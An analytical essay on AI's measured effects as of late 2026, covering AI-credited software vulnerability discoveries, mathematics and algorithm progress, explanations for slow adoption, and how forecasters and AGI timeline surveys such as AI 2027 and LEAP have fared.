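Individuals can look for a software flaw or a mathematical proof without reorganising a company. So if AI is very capable but firms are slow to use it, its effects should appear first in fields like these. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries since the start of 2026.

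The clearest change was in security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The table covers cURL, a program for transferring data; OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic; the Firefox browser; and Microsoft's products.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
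| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI may have contributed to more discoveries than these credits show, but people also spent more on looking for flaws. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones, so the totals overstate the practical effect. Across all software, the number of flaws discovered rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so exploitation could still rise as sharply as discoveries.

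METR found that AI had probably accelerated mathematics, but that the effect was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers almost doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily contain more discoveries. Researchers had also used AI to solve three problems on well-known lists that year, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence became much stronger in the autumn, with the proofs of the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

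The study found no clear acceleration in algorithms' efficiency gains. Stockfish, a chess program, had improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and continued at that pace. Gurobi, a program for solving planning problems, became only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release, after gains of 9% to 13% in each of the previous three releases. AI had made five of the improvements in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, but they accounted for little of the total progress.

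This is surprising, because computers can easily check these improvements. It is also some evidence against self-accelerating improvement, since AI research depends on more efficient algorithms. However, AI companies have good reasons to keep such discoveries secret, and METR's data cover only public ones. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

### Three explanations for the small effects

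Current AI may be too unreliable to save much time. It may instead be good enough already but spreading slowly because people need time to learn what it can do and regulators need time to approve it. Or firms may be using AI without making the changes that would make it valuable, as factory owners first did with electric motors.

All three can produce the same statistics. A 1% rise in productivity could mean that workers use AI for 4% of their hours and save a quarter of that time, or that they use it for 40% of their hours and save a fortieth. The surveys show that most people use AI for a few hours a week at most, so low use is the immediate reason for the small total gain. But they might use it so little because it isn't good enough for the rest of their work.

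There is evidence for each explanation. The failures in Epoch's office tasks and the rejected code show that capability is still a limit. Radiology suggests that a profession can survive even without a known advantage over AI. Tabarrok reports that 64% of the businesses using AI told the Census Bureau they had changed nothing to use it, while only 15% had built new workflows. If firms must reorganise to profit from a new technology, most have not begun. Arena Magazine similarly argues that early productivity figures for past technologies were of little use in predicting their eventual effects.

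The discoveries fit a mixture of explanations. AI had a large effect on finding software flaws but no visible effect on public algorithms. One person with a model can do the whole job in both fields, so slow diffusion is a poor explanation for the lack of effect on algorithms.

Economists could separate the explanations better by following firms that use the same model for several years. If productivity kept rising during that time, the cause would have to be learning or reorganisation. If it rose only when the firms switched to a better model, model capability was probably the main limit.

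### Could AI spread like workers instead of tools?

Critics doubt that electricity is the right precedent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the labour market may change slowly. But it argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because its effects could be gradual at first and then speed up.

*Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, explains how adoption might speed up. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could adapt itself to the job as it is. A company could also make a million copies of an AI that had gained valuable experience as an engineer. And if a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries adopted AI early and did well, their competitors would have to follow or lose business.

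The argument is strong if such an AI exists. Firms already have ways to hire workers, explain the job and check the results. American employers hire about five million people a month without reorganizing each time. An AI that could join a firm on the same terms would avoid much of the delay that came with electrification.

Even AI that could replace workers completely would take time to spread. Driverless taxis need no driver, but companies are still introducing them one area at a time. Hospitals and courts may want a person to be legally responsible however good the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, although this reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

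Current AI still has trouble learning a job as a new employee does, so it is not a worker in this sense. The adoption data so far therefore describe the spread of a tool, and are weak evidence about how fast an artificial worker would spread.

### Slow diffusion and AGI

Slow adoption of AI does not show that its capabilities will stop short of AGI. Business surveys measure how much people use AI and what they gain from it. Developers could keep improving their models, and even build AGI, while only a third of businesses used AI.

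Slow adoption could still hold back AI's capabilities indirectly. AI companies need revenue, or investors who expect it, to pay for larger data centres, and OpenAI's losses are about as large as its revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, developers can't teach AI to do many jobs until firms let it try them.

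The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can improve at some tasks without customers, since they can practise proofs on their own. Models are more likely to need customers to improve at work such as therapy or management, where the necessary experience comes from dealing with real people. For such work, slow adoption would delay AGI as well as its economic effects.

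## Forecasting records and surveys of experts

Nobody can yet check whether AI will take decades to transform the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or reach superintelligence by 2030, as Patel expects. But enough shorter-range forecasts can now be checked to show who has underestimated AI progress and who has overestimated it.

### A forecasting tournament from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal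 level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Status quo bias should have made them underestimate that too, so it doesn't explain their record well. The tie doesn't show that AI specialists are no better than superforecasters at predicting AI, because the tournament also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

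### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that he too had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

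Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
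| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He thinks he went wrong partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When a model is just beginning to solve a test, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats it as a gain of two percentage points will expect a model that scores 10% to reach only 12% next.

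The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all cover the same period. If one cause, such as better reinforcement learning, kept AI on the faster trend, it would have made most of these forecasts too low. Todd's median revenue forecast for all the leading companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may instead have been too high.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium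 Prize problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026.

### Time horizons

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half of the 24 hours in February. For the forecast to hold, horizons would have to double only once in the next ten months, though they had recently been doubling about every four months. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra revised it to a guess of more than 100 hours.

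The new guess may be impossible to score. Cotra doubted that METR could write enough hard tasks, and wondered whether a time horizon still means much for projects of several weeks, since people can split most of those into shorter tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already uncertain. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably.

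A model nearly reached the end-of-year forecasts of LEAP's members while they were still being surveyed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

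Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the rate METR had published in March 2025. METR's more recent estimates of the doubling time were already shorter. At the seven-month rate, the 80% horizon would have reached eight hours in 2027. The experts' median date for that level was 2030, which implies a marked slowdown.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

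Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better at predicting 2025, though not perfectly. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%.

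Staff of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also overestimated some scores. Of those who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. All three had predicted faster progress than occurred.

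*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, while AI's contribution to software research fell behind. They also found an error in the time-horizon curve they had published with the scenario. The time horizons METR measured had grown at 66% of that curve's pace, but at 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

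AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent forecasters much more harshly. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site covers the "loudest" predictions, so these five don't show how accurate forecasters are in general. It also grades each prediction as right or wrong, whereas Todd considers how late the predicted event was. By Todd's standard, Amodei's prediction was a much smaller mistake than Musk's.

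Predictions of human-level AI have failed for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed futurists' predictions in 2022, found both the predictions and the reasoning behind them generally wrong.

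### How the sceptics' predictions fared

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu later assessed the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu found that Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, while revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, rose by 15% and then 23%. Zitron gave no date for the companies' decline, so it could still happen, but growth at Meta and Alphabet has sped up since his talk.

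Sceptics of AI's abilities have a mixed record:

| Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ruthenis (2025): models can solve only close variations on problems in their training data | Failed |
| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning will not help much where answers are hard to check | Partly held |
| Ruthenis: AGI will probably come from a different approach, in the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Effective Altruism Forum post (2025): scaling will not produce general intelligence | Held so far, but gives no date |
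| kubb (2025): in 2027 AI will be unable to build software that solves a real problem | Failed early |
| kubb: AI will also be unable to teach, operate heavy machinery or write a compelling novel | Due in 2027 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025): AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting | Held so far, with a tie |

Another sceptical post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that people will broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing. The deadline for this prediction has not passed either, although the evidence from late 2026 is against it.

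Some individual disagreements have been easier to settle. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and that the psychologist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen replied that it would need one or two. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test. The following month, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his scepticism in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

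Sceptics have mostly been wrong when they predicted that AI would not soon be able to do a specific task. Their claims about AGI have not been proven wrong, but this is partly because most are vague or concern the 2030s.

### How the dates in *AI 2027* changed

The title of *AI 2027* refers to the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of AGI. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Newspapers later compared 2027 with new medians, which overstated how far the forecasts had moved back. The table is based on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

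| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because Lifland and a colleague had persuaded him that there is a large gap between high benchmark scores and useful work. Lifland adopted a later date in July 2025, after corrections to their model and evidence that AI was slowing programmers down. By November both thought that progress was slower than in the scenario, and a new model gave later dates.

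In April 2026 they reversed their previous revision and forecast earlier dates. METR's revised tasks and newly tested models, including Opus 4.6, indicated that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Sales of coding agents were rising quickly, and Kokotajlo also decided that AI could automate programming with an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three.

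The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates only slightly. It added two ways to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. One extrapolates revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that the milestone required programmers to be 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His overall median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, but Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

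All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the forecasters concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The largest change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the version of their model by Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will equal or beat top experts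 at virtually everything before 2028.

They tried several simple extrapolations, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the extrapolations depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. The 1.7 figure is roughly 2^0.8, a doubled pace with four-fifths of the effect credited to AI. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the figure falls below about 1.4.

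Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts often. If they use all their evidence, they should be unable to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later, and these dates have moved both ways. But within two years, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved more than three years later and then back again, so the November dates are provisional.

### What surveys of experts asked

Most other experts expect AGI much later, or from a different approach. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This is not a prediction of a plateau, because someone could agree and still expect a new approach to produce AGI by 2030. It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models, which were only months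 old, as a current approach.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

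News reports often leave out this condition. The experts' implied probability of AGI was about 20% by 2039 and roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050, so their overall median is later than 2050. Both groups' headline dates lie 21 to 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common in older predictions.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of experts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answers gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

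An earlier LEAP question, about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, had a different problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario could not answer "none of these". The question also asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, and the institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. These can differ, because someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a few panelists to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

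Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Digest's volunteers had sought out a survey about rapid AI progress, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Company staff may know more about unreleased models than academics do, but they profit if people believe that AGI is near.

LEAP and the AI Futures Project both require AI to excel at almost all cognitive work, so definitions don't explain why LEAP's dates are so much later. LEAP's members answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and their views had been shifting. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. On this scale, 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Experts now give a 35%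 chance to level 8 and the same chance to the two levels above it combined.

### Does underestimating benchmarks mean underestimating AGI?

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how fast AI improves and how far it has to go. If AGI is *G* points away on some index and AI gains *v* points a year, AGI will arrive in *G*/*v* years. Someone who expected AGI in 24 years and learns that *v* is twice what they thought should now expect it in 12. But they may also have misjudged *G*. Epoch's tests of office work should raise the estimate of *G* for anyone who thought a model that could solve nearly all of FrontierMath could also do most office jobs. If *G* is also twice the original estimate, the forecast remains 24 years.

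The AI Digest survey supports this distinction, because people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the results of 2025 no better than those who expected it later. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks show about progress towards AGI, so fast progress on benchmarks can't resolve their disagreement.

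In mathematics, the benchmarks were a better guide than Todd had expected. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but models crossed it within about a year. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

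These errors are a good reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, because its members have repeatedly underestimated progress. How much earlier depends on the distance to AGI, which we can't work out from their mistakes about test scores. The 2022 tournament may eventually help. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's questions about 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over longer periods.
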